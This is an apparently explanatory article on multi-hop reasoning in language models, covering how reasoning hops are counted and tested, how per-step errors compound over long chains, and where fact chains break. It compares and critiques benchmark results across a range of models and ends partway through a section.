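# Multi-hop reasoning in language models and step-distance penalties as a measure of brittleness

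## What a reasoning hop is and how chains are tested

Multi-hop reasoning means answering a question by linking several facts or operations, where each step depends on the result of the previous one. An example is "What element has the atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and the element with atomic number 86 is radon. The intermediate result, 86, appears in neither the question nor the answer. Greenblatt (2026) tested a range of language models on questions like this in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*.

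Each of the two lookups is a hop, an inference step whose output the next step needs. The ordered series of hops from question to answer is the reasoning chain, and the number of hops a task requires is its chain depth, N, which is 2 here. The 86 is the bridge entity, the unstated intermediate answer that connects one hop to the next. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) used the term for Thom Yorke in a question about when the singer of Radiohead was born. The 86 has the same role, although it is a number.

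A model can get to radon in two ways. The first is chain of thought, in which the model writes out the intermediate result (Tesla died at 86, so the question is about element 86) and then answers. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) describes how prompts such as "think step-by-step" get ordinary models to do this. A reasoning model is trained to write long chains of thought before it answers. The second way is latent reasoning, in which the model does both lookups inside the network and answers at once.

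Any claim about how many hops a model can handle depends heavily on whether the model can reason in writing. In Greenblatt's test, Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single hops right, and 96.8% of the full two- to four-hop questions when it could reason in writing. When models had to answer immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions, and no model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. The Gemini results were helped by a count from 1 to 300 placed after the question, which gave the network extra room to compute.

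Per-step accuracy, p, is the chance that a model does a step correctly given that all earlier steps were correct. This condition avoids counting one mistake twice. For example, a model that wrongly puts Tesla's age at death at 87 and then correctly names francium as element 87 has made only one mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that step accuracy is not constant when models carry out long sequences.

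Reasoning is brittle if it succeeds on short or familiar chains but fails when more steps of the same kind are added. Anand and colleagues list brittle multi-step inference among the recurring failures in a survey of more than 300 papers. It is hard to ensure that the added steps are of the same kind. If a model fails at three hops because it never learned a fact the third hop needs, a test must distinguish this ignorance from brittleness.

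### Tests that chain facts

Many multi-hop tests chain facts about the world, which the model either remembers or finds in documents supplied with the question. HotpotQA is the best-known early example. Yang and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and asked them to write questions that needed both, collecting 112,779. In one version of the test, the model gets the two necessary paragraphs shuffled among eight irrelevant ones. In the other, it has to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.

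Only some of these questions are chains. Yang and colleagues classified a sample of 100 and found that 42 required the solver to identify a bridge entity and then use it to answer the second hop. Another 27 involved comparing two things, 15 involved finding something that met several conditions, and about 6 needed only one paragraph. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Do Multi-hop Readers Dream of Reasoning Chains?* that no question in HotpotQA needs more than two hops. The dataset therefore cannot show how accuracy changes as chains get longer.

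In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built multi-hop questions from single-hop questions in five existing data sets. They joined two questions whenever the answer to one was a named entity that the other mentioned, and workers then wrote each combination as one natural question. For example, "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" joins a question whose answer is Sam Nujoma to one asking who succeeded him. To check that the later hop depended on the earlier one, Trivedi and colleagues deleted the shared entity from the later question and discarded the pair if a trained model could still answer it well. The finished data set has 24,814 answerable questions of two to four hops. Researchers still use it. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (November 2026), for example, includes an evaluation on MuSiQue's 2,417 development questions.

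The main strength of fact chains with a known decomposition is that a tester can pose the hops one at a time and see which of them fails. MuSiQue allows this because it keeps every sub-question with its answer. Greenblatt's 99.7% on single hops similarly makes ignorance an unlikely explanation for the failures at greater depth. Designers can also prevent models from answering from memory by inventing the facts. Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026), in *CRiT-QA*, rewrote MuSiQue's chains around fictional entities, and the two models they tested without the accompanying paragraphs (Qwen2.5-7B and Gemini 2.5 Pro) answered no questions exactly right.

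Fact chains are poor at holding the kind of step fixed. The first hop of a question may concern a birthplace and the third a currency or a conquest, and one of these may be harder to find. Some data sets change the kind of step on purpose. *MoreHopQA* (Schnitzler, Ho and colleagues, 2024) extends two-hop questions with arithmetic, commonsense or symbolic reasoning, so that a question about someone's date of birth becomes a question about the date a week later. If a model does worse on the longer version, the cause could be the extra hop, the different kind of reasoning it requires, or both.

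### Tests that repeat a rule

The alternative is to give the model a few simple rules and have it apply them repeatedly. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-by-three grid and a list of N instructions (rotate it, swap the corners, shift it). The model must work out the final layout. N runs from 5 to 50, with the same mix of operations at every depth. This is state tracking, which means keeping an exact record of something that changes step by step.

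In *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads one symbol on a tape, finds the matching rule in a table, overwrites the symbol and moves one place left or right. The models had to simulate 116 such machines, which halt after 8 to 128 moves. Each run stopped at the first error, the earliest step at which the model's working departs from the correct chain. Accuracy dropped sharply after about 20 moves, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 ever completed a 128-move run. The researchers left nearly all settings at their defaults, so these figures reflect ordinary use and not necessarily how the models perform when set to work most carefully. *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a related task, in which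 the model repeatedly reads, writes and deletes symbols in a string until it reaches a halting condition.

In this kind of task, the prompt contains all the rules, so the model needs no outside knowledge. A short program can check every intermediate state, and it is much easier to attribute a fall in accuracy as N rises to the number of steps. However, the model never has to find a relevant fact or work out which hops a question requires, and those are a large part of what makes real multi-hop questions difficult. Results for one rule also don't carry over to another. Averaged over all depths, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 71.2% on a task in which Chapra and colleagues had it track seven variables, 18.2% on the grid task, and 6.2% on a task about shifting alliances among ten agents.

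### How designers count hops

The depth of a question's reasoning chain depends on how hops are counted, and counting rules differ. Trivedi and colleagues count each node in a graph of dependent steps as a hop, and the graph may branch. One of their four-hop questions asks how many Germans live in a certain colonial holding. The solver has to find which continent Aruba is in and, separately, which country Prazeres is in, combine the two to get Brazil, then look up the number of Germans there. The longest sequence in which each step depends on the one before has only three steps. Of 512 four-hop training questions selected for *Compositional Self-Improvement*, 238 branch and the other 274 form a single chain.

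*Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues, 2025) instead counts each distinct document that supplies evidence as one hop, however much the model takes from it. By that rule, HotpotQA's question "Did LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members?" has two hops, although neither band's line-up depends on the other's. *DocHop-QA* (2025) reports the number of hops and the average number of sub-questions separately. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) uses a stricter rule, counting a hop only if the wording of the question would force a solver to go through it.

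A solver may need fewer or more steps than the question's designer counted. Greenblatt left out questions like the birthday of the 17th US president, because "17th US president" and "Andrew Johnson" occur together so often that a model hardly has to look anything up to connect them, so the question is closer to one hop than two. Other questions have shortcuts that let a solver reach the right answer without performing every hop.

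A hop count can also leave out work the model has to do. Greenblatt's questions often include a sum (such as adding an atomic number to 1900 to get the year of a Nobel Prize) that does not count as a hop. In the instructions Lima and colleagues wrote, each move of a Turing machine takes seven sub-steps, so a 128-move run involves 896 sub-steps. Putting "128 steps" and "four hops" on one scale would therefore be a mistake.

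Models also take unnecessary steps. Yadav and colleagues tested six reasoning models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and recorded how many hops each question required and how many the model made. The most persistent error was making too many hops.

### Longer chains and longer inputs

Adding hops usually adds text, since each new link needs another fact. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) gives two examples from CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relations: a two-hop story with two relations and a five-hop story with five. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) reports that questions with many hops also typically come with longer contexts in WikiHop, an older fact-chaining set.

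Distractors can make the amount of text grow much faster as hops are added. Yun and colleagues give each N-hop question N false chains, one branching off the true chain at each hop. If every false hop needs its own paragraph, a two-hop question comes with three misleading paragraphs and a four-hop question with ten. Qwen2.5-7B gave exact answers to 22.8% of two-hop questions and 12.8% of four-hop questions, but this comparison can't separate the effect of the extra hops from that of the extra text.

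MuSiQue avoids most of the problem by supplying 20 paragraphs regardless of hop count. *PhantomWiki* (2025) addresses it more thoroughly by generating fictional worlds in which the tester sets the number of reasoning steps and the number of documents independently. *NovelHopQA* (2025) varies both hop depth and context length, using passages from novels that run from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens (word pieces), while older sets stop at a few thousand.

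Lima and colleagues also varied length separately from depth by changing how much was written on the tape at the start. Longer tapes hurt performance, but less than additional moves did. However, the models did better overall with longer requests that included the whole record of earlier moves than with requests that included only the current tape. Lima and colleagues suspect that the earlier worked steps act as examples. If so, the effect of added length depends on what the extra text contains.

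### What one average hides

Most benchmarks summarize these results as a single percentage, which depends heavily on the mix of depths in the data set. MuSiQue's development set has 1,252 two-hop questions, 760 three-hop questions and 405 four-hop questions. A model that loses ten points on the four-hop questions alone loses fewer than two points overall, and a model that gets all of them wrong can still score 83%.

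Equal numbers at each depth do not cure this. Chapra and colleagues ran 40 trials per model at every depth of the grid task, and two of their models came out almost level on average:

| Steps | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (chat model), % correct | 70 | 43 | 23 | 10 | 23 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 19.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, % correct | 58 | 25 | 15 | 8 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 8 | 15 | 10 | 18.2 |

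DeepSeek's model does better than Claude on short chains, but at 50 steps Claude solves four out of 40 and DeepSeek's model solves none. This reversal rests on so few successes that it would be rash to conclude much about these two models in particular. But users with ten-step tasks and users with fifty-step tasks have different reasons to care about these rows, and the last column doesn't help either group.

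A step-distance penalty is meant to restore some of that shape to the score. The term covers any scoring rule that adjusts credit according to chain depth, the position of the first error, or the gap between the steps a model took and the steps the task required. There is no standard formula.

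## How small errors per step add up over a chain

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time. This is the simplest explanation of why accuracy falls as chains get longer, since it assumes only occasional mistakes. If accuracy falls much faster or more slowly than it would from occasional mistakes alone, another factor is involved.

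### The formula and the horizon

Suppose an answer is right only if all N steps leading to it are right. Let p₁ be the chance that the model gets the first step right, p₂ the chance that it gets the second right given that the first was right, and so on. By the chain rule of probability:

P(all N steps correct) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N

For any model on any task, the probability that a whole chain is correct is the product of each step's probability of being correct given that all earlier steps were correct. The usual formula also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, so each term equals the same p and the product over N steps is p^N. For p = 0.95 and N = 10, this is about 0.60.

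If each step has an error rate of ε = 1 − p, a chain of N steps succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^N. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that this never exceeds e^(−εN). The product εN is the expected number of errors in the chain, so a chain that averages one error has at most a 37% chance of containing none.

The horizon, H, is the depth at which success falls to a chosen level, s. Setting p^H equal to s and taking logarithms gives H = ln(s)/ln(p).

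| Per-step accuracy, p | Success over 10 steps | Success over 50 steps | 50% horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% | 6.6 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% | 13.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 693 |

When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues) uses this to argue that short tests understate progress. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% gains only 0.9 percentage points on a single-step test, but its horizon becomes ten times as long.

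The horizon also depends heavily on the success threshold s. At p = 0.99, the 50% horizon is 69 steps, the 80% horizon is 22 steps, and the 99% horizon is one step.

### Fitting one error rate per task

Chapra and colleagues fitted this formula to 6,000 trials on the grid, variable and alliance tasks of the Complexity Ceiling Benchmark (June 2026). In the variable task, the model applies shifts and additions to seven variables, each holding a digit, while keeping all seven digits different. In the alliance task, each new alliance or rivalry between two of ten agents can imply others, so the model has to update every implied relationship and then say how one agent regards another.

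Five models did 40 trials at every depth of all three tasks. The models wrote out the state after every step, but none was a reasoning model. For each model and task, Chapra and colleagues found the value of p that made the observed numbers of correct answers most likely. They also recorded the average position of the first error in failed trials, which appears here in brackets:

| Model | Grid | Variables | Alliances |
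|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.929 (8.5) | 0.987 (17.7) | 0.863 (4.3) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.930 (9.2) | 0.950 (11.9) | 0.736 (3.4) |
| DeepSeek (chat model) | 0.924 (8.1) | 0.955 (9.9) | 0.684 (3.5) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.688 (3.2) | 0.634 (3.3) | no usable fit (2.9) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.634 (3.5) | 0.767 (3.9) | no usable fit (3.0) |

Small differences in per-step accuracy (p) lead to large differences in the 50% horizon, the number of steps at which the chance of an error-free chain falls to half. Claude's p of 0.987 on the variable task gives a horizon of about 53 steps, while its p of 0.863 on the alliance task gives 4.7 steps. In the alliance task, 1,953 of the 2,000 trials failed, because a single wrong relationship spreads to every relationship that depends on it.

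Across the benchmark, 14.5% of correct answers followed a chain with an error in at least one step. For Claude, the share was 8% on the variable task and 56% on the alliance task, where it got few answers right. Chapra and colleagues checked 20 such alliance answers for valid alternative routes and found none, so these were probably lucky guesses.

Chapra and colleagues also tried to improve Claude's results on 15 alliance updates by changing the prompt, with 20 trials per version. Claude got none right with the standard prompt or when told to restate every agent's beliefs after each update. The instruction to restate made its responses only 6% longer, which is very little for so much restating, so it may not have changed how Claude worked. A strict output format and an explicit statement of the update rule also produced no correct answers. Marking each agent's position with a numbered slot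 produced four correct answers out of 20. They suspect that the models' architecture is the limit, but this test is weak evidence for that, because a change of layout raised accuracy from 0% to 20%.

### Where the formula misses

Chapra and colleagues report that the formula explains more than 90% of the variation in accuracy on the grid and variable tasks, with no systematic pattern in what remains. Their figures for individual models do not all bear this out. Claude and Gemini have almost the same p on the grid task, so the formula predicts almost the same curve for both:

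| Steps | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted from p = 0.929, % | 69 | 48 | 33 | 23 | 16 | 11 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, % correct | 58 | 25 | 15 | 8 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 8 | 15 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, % correct | 65 | 55 | 35 | 10 | 18 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 3 | 0 |

Gemini follows the prediction fairly well. Claude does much worse than predicted up to 20 steps and better than predicted from 35 steps on, and the formula explains only about a quarter of the variation in its results. With 40 trials per depth, chance could explain some of the gap between prediction and results, but not all of it. If Claude's true success rate at 45 steps were 4%, it would get six or more out of 40 right less than one time in 100.

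One possible cause is that some puzzles are easier than others. A model with a constant per-step accuracy of 0.98 on half the puzzles and 0.80 on the other half would solve 46% of all puzzles at ten steps. A single error rate fitted to that result predicts 2% at 50 steps, but the model would solve 18%, nearly all of them from the easier half. Lucky answers could also contribute, since 21% of Claude's correct grid answers followed faulty working.

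The alliance task shows the same pattern. For Claude, the formula predicts 48% at five steps and 23% at ten, but the observed rates were 35% and 5%, so the 4.7-step horizon is probably too long. No trial had fewer than five steps, and a fit to the five-step result alone would give a horizon of 3.3 steps.

The formula closely fits Claude's results on the variable task. It predicts 88% accuracy at ten steps and 52% at 50, and Claude scored 90% and 55%. But DeepSeek's model scored 38% at five steps and 53% at 20, where the formula predicts 79% and 40%. The rise may be chance, since extra steps of the same kind cannot make a chain easier. The low score at five steps is harder to explain by small errors adding up. It looks more like a failure that affects some trials regardless of length, such as misreading a rule.

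Other studies find sudden drops in accuracy. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), GPT-4o-mini solved every problem with up to four dependent steps and none with five or more, and all seven models tested were at zero by 12 steps. The paper attributes this to compounding errors and gives a 5% error rate per step as an illustration, but at that rate a model would still solve 54% of 12-step problems. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) revisits an older example from 2023, when GPT-4 was right 59% of the time when multiplying three-digit numbers and 4% of the time with four-digit numbers. Long multiplication takes nine single-digit products for three-digit numbers and 16 for four-digit numbers. If each product were one step and every step had the same chance of being correct, accuracy on the four-digit problems would have been about 39%.

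A good fit to geometric decay (the p^N shape) does not show that the error rate is constant. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine mostly older models on four kinds of task, and geometric decay fitted better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of 36 combinations. Yet average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. For GPT-4o, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also rejects a constant error rate. Serval (2026) points out in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* that constant and rising error rates can produce similar curves, so it is better to measure errors step by step.

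A fitted p is still a useful summary within the range of depths tested, but it is a poor guide to performance at 200 steps when the longest test had 50.

### Errors that lead to more errors

When success requires every step to be right, a run fails at its first error, so later errors don't affect the success rate. Chapra and colleagues argue that p^N is too optimistic because one mistake makes the next more likely, but that effect doesn't change p, which covers only steps that a model reaches without a mistake.

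The effect of clustered errors depends on how a researcher estimates p. Suppose a model makes 50 errors in 100 runs of ten steps each, so its average step accuracy is 95%. If the errors fall independently, about 60 runs contain none. If they fall five to a run, 90 runs contain none. Clustering therefore makes p^N underestimate the share of error-free runs when p is an average over all steps, including those after a mistake.

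*Beyond pass@1* (2026) analyzed 23,392 runs of agents, which are models that act through tools. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. At that rate, it would complete 33% of tasks four times as long, but it completed only 22.2%. The paper attributes the gap to errors that persist once made. But if each quarter of a long task were as hard as a short task, persistent errors would push success above 33%. A likelier explanation is that later steps are harder, or that models get worse at them even without earlier errors.

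Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 five-letter words. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number, and added it to a running total, so it needed no outside knowledge or planning. All but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

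Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen proportion of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, whether or not that total was right. With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone lowered their accuracy. Very large models (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) stayed nearly perfect. But all of these models did worse as the proportion of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue an error-filled record with more errors.

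A model can carry an earlier mistake forward without making new ones, so a wrong total alone is not evidence of self-conditioning. Serval showed this with Qwen3-8B, which had to number a long series of records and made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval changed one number in the model's history to be ten too high, the model continued counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. A reminder of the true count before each message brought all 20 runs back to the correct count within two steps.

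*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much earlier errors contribute to later ones. The researchers tested models on chains of up to eight tool calls, in which each result determined the next call. On six-call chains, Llama 3.1 8B got 57% of calls right when given a correct history, but only 18% when working from its own. Most of this gap came from the scoring, which compared each call with the original correct chain. When the researchers instead scored each call by whether it followed correctly from the value the model actually had, an earlier error reduced the chance of a correct next call by about 15% for Llama and about 32% for ALLaM-2-7B, another small model. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that earlier mistakes did more harm in this task than any decline in the models' reasoning.

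### What extended reasoning changed

In the running-total task, Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers in their reasoning. Training by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results over plausible continuations, may also have helped. Prompting ordinary Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning.

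Written reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list of words that a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed at most six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If errors came at a constant rate, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. Adding a list doesn't have to be done in order, so the researchers also tested models on multiplying a series of small matrices. Models without written reasoning could not multiply even two, and reasoning again helped substantially.

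Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had gpt-oss-120b compute a cryptographic hash through 196 dependent tool calls, copying four large numbers from each stage to the next. It got the exact result in 21 of 34 completed runs, though another 71 runs, some of them aborted development runs, never produced a result. When they removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context, its success rate collapsed. Pai and Xian present these results as evidence against the p^N barrier, but p^196 equals 21/34 when the per-step accuracy p is about 0.9975. The failed runs are stronger evidence against it, because seven of the long ones jumped from round 39 to round 48 of the calculation, and errors at a constant rate would not keep occurring at the same point.

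These models are from 2025, but newer ones still lose accuracy on harder tasks as the number of steps grows. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code that runs a physically valid 3D scene. At 13 steps, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (run through Claude Code) scored about a fifth as high as on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra lost the least when run through OpenAI's Codex tool.

### Correcting mistakes

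The formula also assumes that a model never recovers from an error. In practice, a model may correct a wrong total, so the final answer can be right even though one step was wrong.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) uses a simple model to illustrate how much recovering from errors could matter. In the model, a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If contaminated runs never recover, about 5% of runs are clean after 100 steps, as p^N predicts. If they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% are clean. The rates are invented, but the model shows that an agent can become much more reliable over a long task by recovering from mistakes, without making fewer of them.

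Real agents seem to recover much less often than they could. Wang and colleagues used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error. The sample contains only failed runs, so we can't tell from it how often agents catch mistakes and go on to succeed.

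Asking models to check their work does not reliably help either. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the running total before each turn, Gemma 3 models did better at first but then ran out of context sooner. Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

Some tests cannot detect whether a model recovers from an error. In the tool-call task, the correct values after an error depended on constants hidden from the model, so a model that had gone wrong could not work them out. Noorain and colleagues note that a model that corrected itself 20% of the time would have produced the same scores as one that never did.

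### Overload within a step

A longer chain gives a model more chances to make a mistake, and it may also make each step harder. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) separate these two effects in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound*. They use a product of conditional probabilities to describe how errors accumulate across steps, and a result from information theory to describe overload within a step.

The information-theoretic argument concerns a model that answers in a single pass, using only the text supplied. Let β be the uncertainty about the answer given the question and the text, measured in bits, and let C be the entropy of the model's output, which limits how much information the output can carry. An output cannot remove more uncertainty than its own entropy, so if β is larger than C, at least β − C bits remain. Fano's inequality, a standard theorem, turns remaining uncertainty into a minimum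 error rate. With |A| possible answers, this gives:

h(Acc) + (1 − Acc) × log₂(|A| − 1) ≥ β − C

Acc is accuracy, and h is the binary entropy function, which is never more than one bit. If all possible answers are about equally likely, the bound simplifies to Acc ≤ (C + 1)/β. The ceiling on accuracy stays at 100% until β reaches C + 1, then falls. With C = 200, for instance, it is 50% when β is 402. Wan and colleagues call this drop the accuracy cliff.

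The theorem is sound, but it probably does not apply to these questions. If the text contains all the facts needed, the question and text together determine the answer, so strictly speaking β is zero and the bound rules nothing out. Wan and colleagues instead treat many candidates as equally plausible because the text is full of similar distractors. That describes the uncertainty of a reader who has not yet worked out the answer, which is different from the quantity in the theorem.

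In practice they estimate β from the number of hops, h, and the length of the text in tokens, L, as β₀ + αLγ^(h−1). They then choose α, β₀, γ and C to fit the results. This makes the curve a description of the data more than a test of the theorem. For Qwen3-14B with chain of thought, the best fit has γ at about 2.1, so each extra hop roughly doubles the estimated demand. At 4,000 tokens the curve gives 0.77 for three hops and 0.37 for four, and the model scored 0.72 and 0.49. (These are F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.)

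The results are more informative than the bound. Wan and colleagues generated 7,200 questions with one to four hops and between 500 and 10,000 tokens of text. These are scores for Qwen3-14B with chain of thought:

| Length of text | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 4,000 tokens | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

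In short texts, extra hops barely lowered the model's score. At 10,000 tokens, it scored 0.96 on single hops. If it had done each of four hops equally well, it would have scored about 0.85, but it scored 0.09. Errors accumulating at the single-hop rate explain only a small part of that drop, so the hops must also have become harder.

Something other than the number of hops may have made the multi-hop questions harder. The program that generated the questions gave four-hop questions 2.8 times as many distractors as single-hop questions, and it put the facts in the text out of order. Both could make each hop more difficult.

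Wan and colleagues also had the model answer one hop per call, discarding its earlier reasoning and rewriting the question with each new result. This relieves overload but still lets errors accumulate. On four-hop questions, the score rose from 0.17 to 0.69 at 8,000 tokens and from 0.09 to 0.30 at 10,000. Both improved scores are still well below those expected from single-hop accuracy. Many of the remaining failures occurred because the rewritten question omitted a condition, such as a date, so the model answered a slightly different question.

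## Where chains of facts break

A wrong answer to a multi-hop question does not show which part of the chain failed. The model may lack one of the facts, or it may have learned them all and fail to combine them. If the facts are in documents, it may miss one. It may also stop before the chain is complete, or keep going when it should have answered. Training on more facts would fix only the first of these problems, so researchers have designed tests to tell them apart.

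### Missing facts and facts that models fail to combine

The simplest test is to ask about each hop separately. Press and colleagues did this in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022). They defined the compositionality gap as the share of multi-hop questions that a model gets wrong, among those whose parts it answers correctly.

Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to longer chains and newer models in *Omanic*. They published 967 four-hop questions, along with the four parts of each question and their answers. One question asks which political party in the home country of the author of *Candida* was founded a certain number of years before 1968, where the number is how many three-member committees a group of seven can form. The solver has to identify the author as Bernard Shaw and his home country as Ireland, calculate that there are 35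 possible committees, and name the Irish party founded in 1933, Fine Gael. Every question includes at least one calculation, and the main version of the test offers four possible answers.

Even when the 15 models had answered each of the four hops correctly in isolation, they got only about 60% of the full questions right when answering directly, a compositionality gap of about 40%. They averaged about 50% across all the questions, so knowing every hop helped by only about 10 points. Chain of thought raised accuracy on the questions where they knew every hop by 21.9 points, to about 82%.

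This suggests that the models had the facts but often failed to combine them without writing out their reasoning. Qwen3-8B, a small model, scored 25.7% when answering directly, about what guessing would achieve, and 56.4% with chain of thought. Changing the prompt cannot add facts to a network, so the model must already have had many of the facts it needed. Some of the improvement may have come from the calculations, though, which are easier to do in writing.

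The multiple-choice format makes the 60% figure hard to interpret. A model that solved 47% of the questions and guessed the rest would score 60%, so the true gap may be larger. But the single hops were also multiple choice, so models guessed some of the facts they appeared to know. GPT-5.4 got 66% of the fourth hops right when answering directly. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know, about one in six of those correct answers was a lucky guess. Some apparent failures to combine facts therefore occurred because the model didn't know one of the facts.

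Chain of thought does not make up for missing facts. It helped less as models failed more hops, and made almost no difference (−0.7 points) when they had failed three of the four. Gu and colleagues call this a knowledge floor. But a model that fails a hop doesn't always lack the fact. GPT-5.4's accuracy on first hops rose from 86% to 94% when it could write out its reasoning first, so asking for an immediate answer underestimates how many facts it has learned.

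### Whether later hops are harder

Gu and colleagues tested each hop in two ways. In independent testing, the model receives the correct answers to the earlier hops. In chain testing, it has to use its own earlier answers, so a mistake can carry forward. These are the results of independent testing for two of the models:

| Model and prompt, % correct | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
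| GPT-5.4, direct | 86 | 87 | 85 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4, chain of thought | 94 | 96 | 93 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | 91 | 88 | 87 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, chain of thought | 94 | 96 | 93 | 80 |

When models answered directly, their average error rate at step four was 33.0% in chain testing, 4.7 points higher than in independent testing. So they got the fourth step wrong about 28% of the time even when everything before it was correct. Mistakes carried over from earlier steps account for only about a seventh of the errors at step four.

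Much of the rest probably arises because the fourth step is a harder question. In the *Candida* example, step one is to identify a play's author, while step four requires a subtraction and then a search for a party by its founding date. Chain of thought raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the fourth step by 14 points even when all the earlier answers were supplied, which suggests that this one hop often contains several steps.

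Gu and colleagues conclude that multi-hop reasoning is inherently more fragile in later hops. This does not follow from their data, because the later hops are also more difficult. A better test would put the same question at different positions in a chain and compare the error rates.

### Evidence that models overlook

When a question comes with documents, the model has to notice the relevant ones before it can combine them. Zhang, Meng and Collier (*Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, 2026) tested how much this matters by moving the evidence around. They gave five small open models 18 documents per question, two of them necessary, and divided the list into thirds.

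On MuSiQue, Ministral-8B answered 29.7% of questions correctly when both necessary documents were in the first third and 18.7% when both were in the middle third. With one document in each, it scored 21.5%, below the average of those scores. Zhang and colleagues call this the weakest link effect and argue that the least visible document limits the whole chain.

Their own results on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which pairs up Wikipedia pages, point to another explanation. When both documents were in the same third of the list, one of them always came first in that third, but when they were in different thirds, their positions within those thirds varied. On questions that lead from one entity to the next, Llama-3.1-8B scored 33.7% with the documents in 1st and 7th place, almost as good as its 34.6% with both in the first third and far better than its 24.8% with both in the middle third. All five models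 show this pattern. Having one necessary document at the very top of the list may therefore matter more than the position of the least visible one.

Zhang and colleagues also tried telling the models which two documents to use. On MuSiQue, this improved every model's accuracy by 2 to 12 points, and it generally helped most when the evidence was in the middle or last third. They conclude that models can usually combine facts but often fail to notice them, and that the compositionality gap is frequently this same failure to notice. But naming two documents also leaves the model much less to search, so they treat the improvement as an upper limit on the effect of overlooked evidence.

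Overlooked documents cannot explain the gap in Omanic, whose questions come without documents. And when Zhang and colleagues gave models only the necessary documents, most answers to MuSiQue questions were still not exactly right:

| Only the necessary documents, % exactly right | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.5 | 35.5 | 32.8 |
| Ministral-8B | 37.4 | 25.8 | 34.8 |
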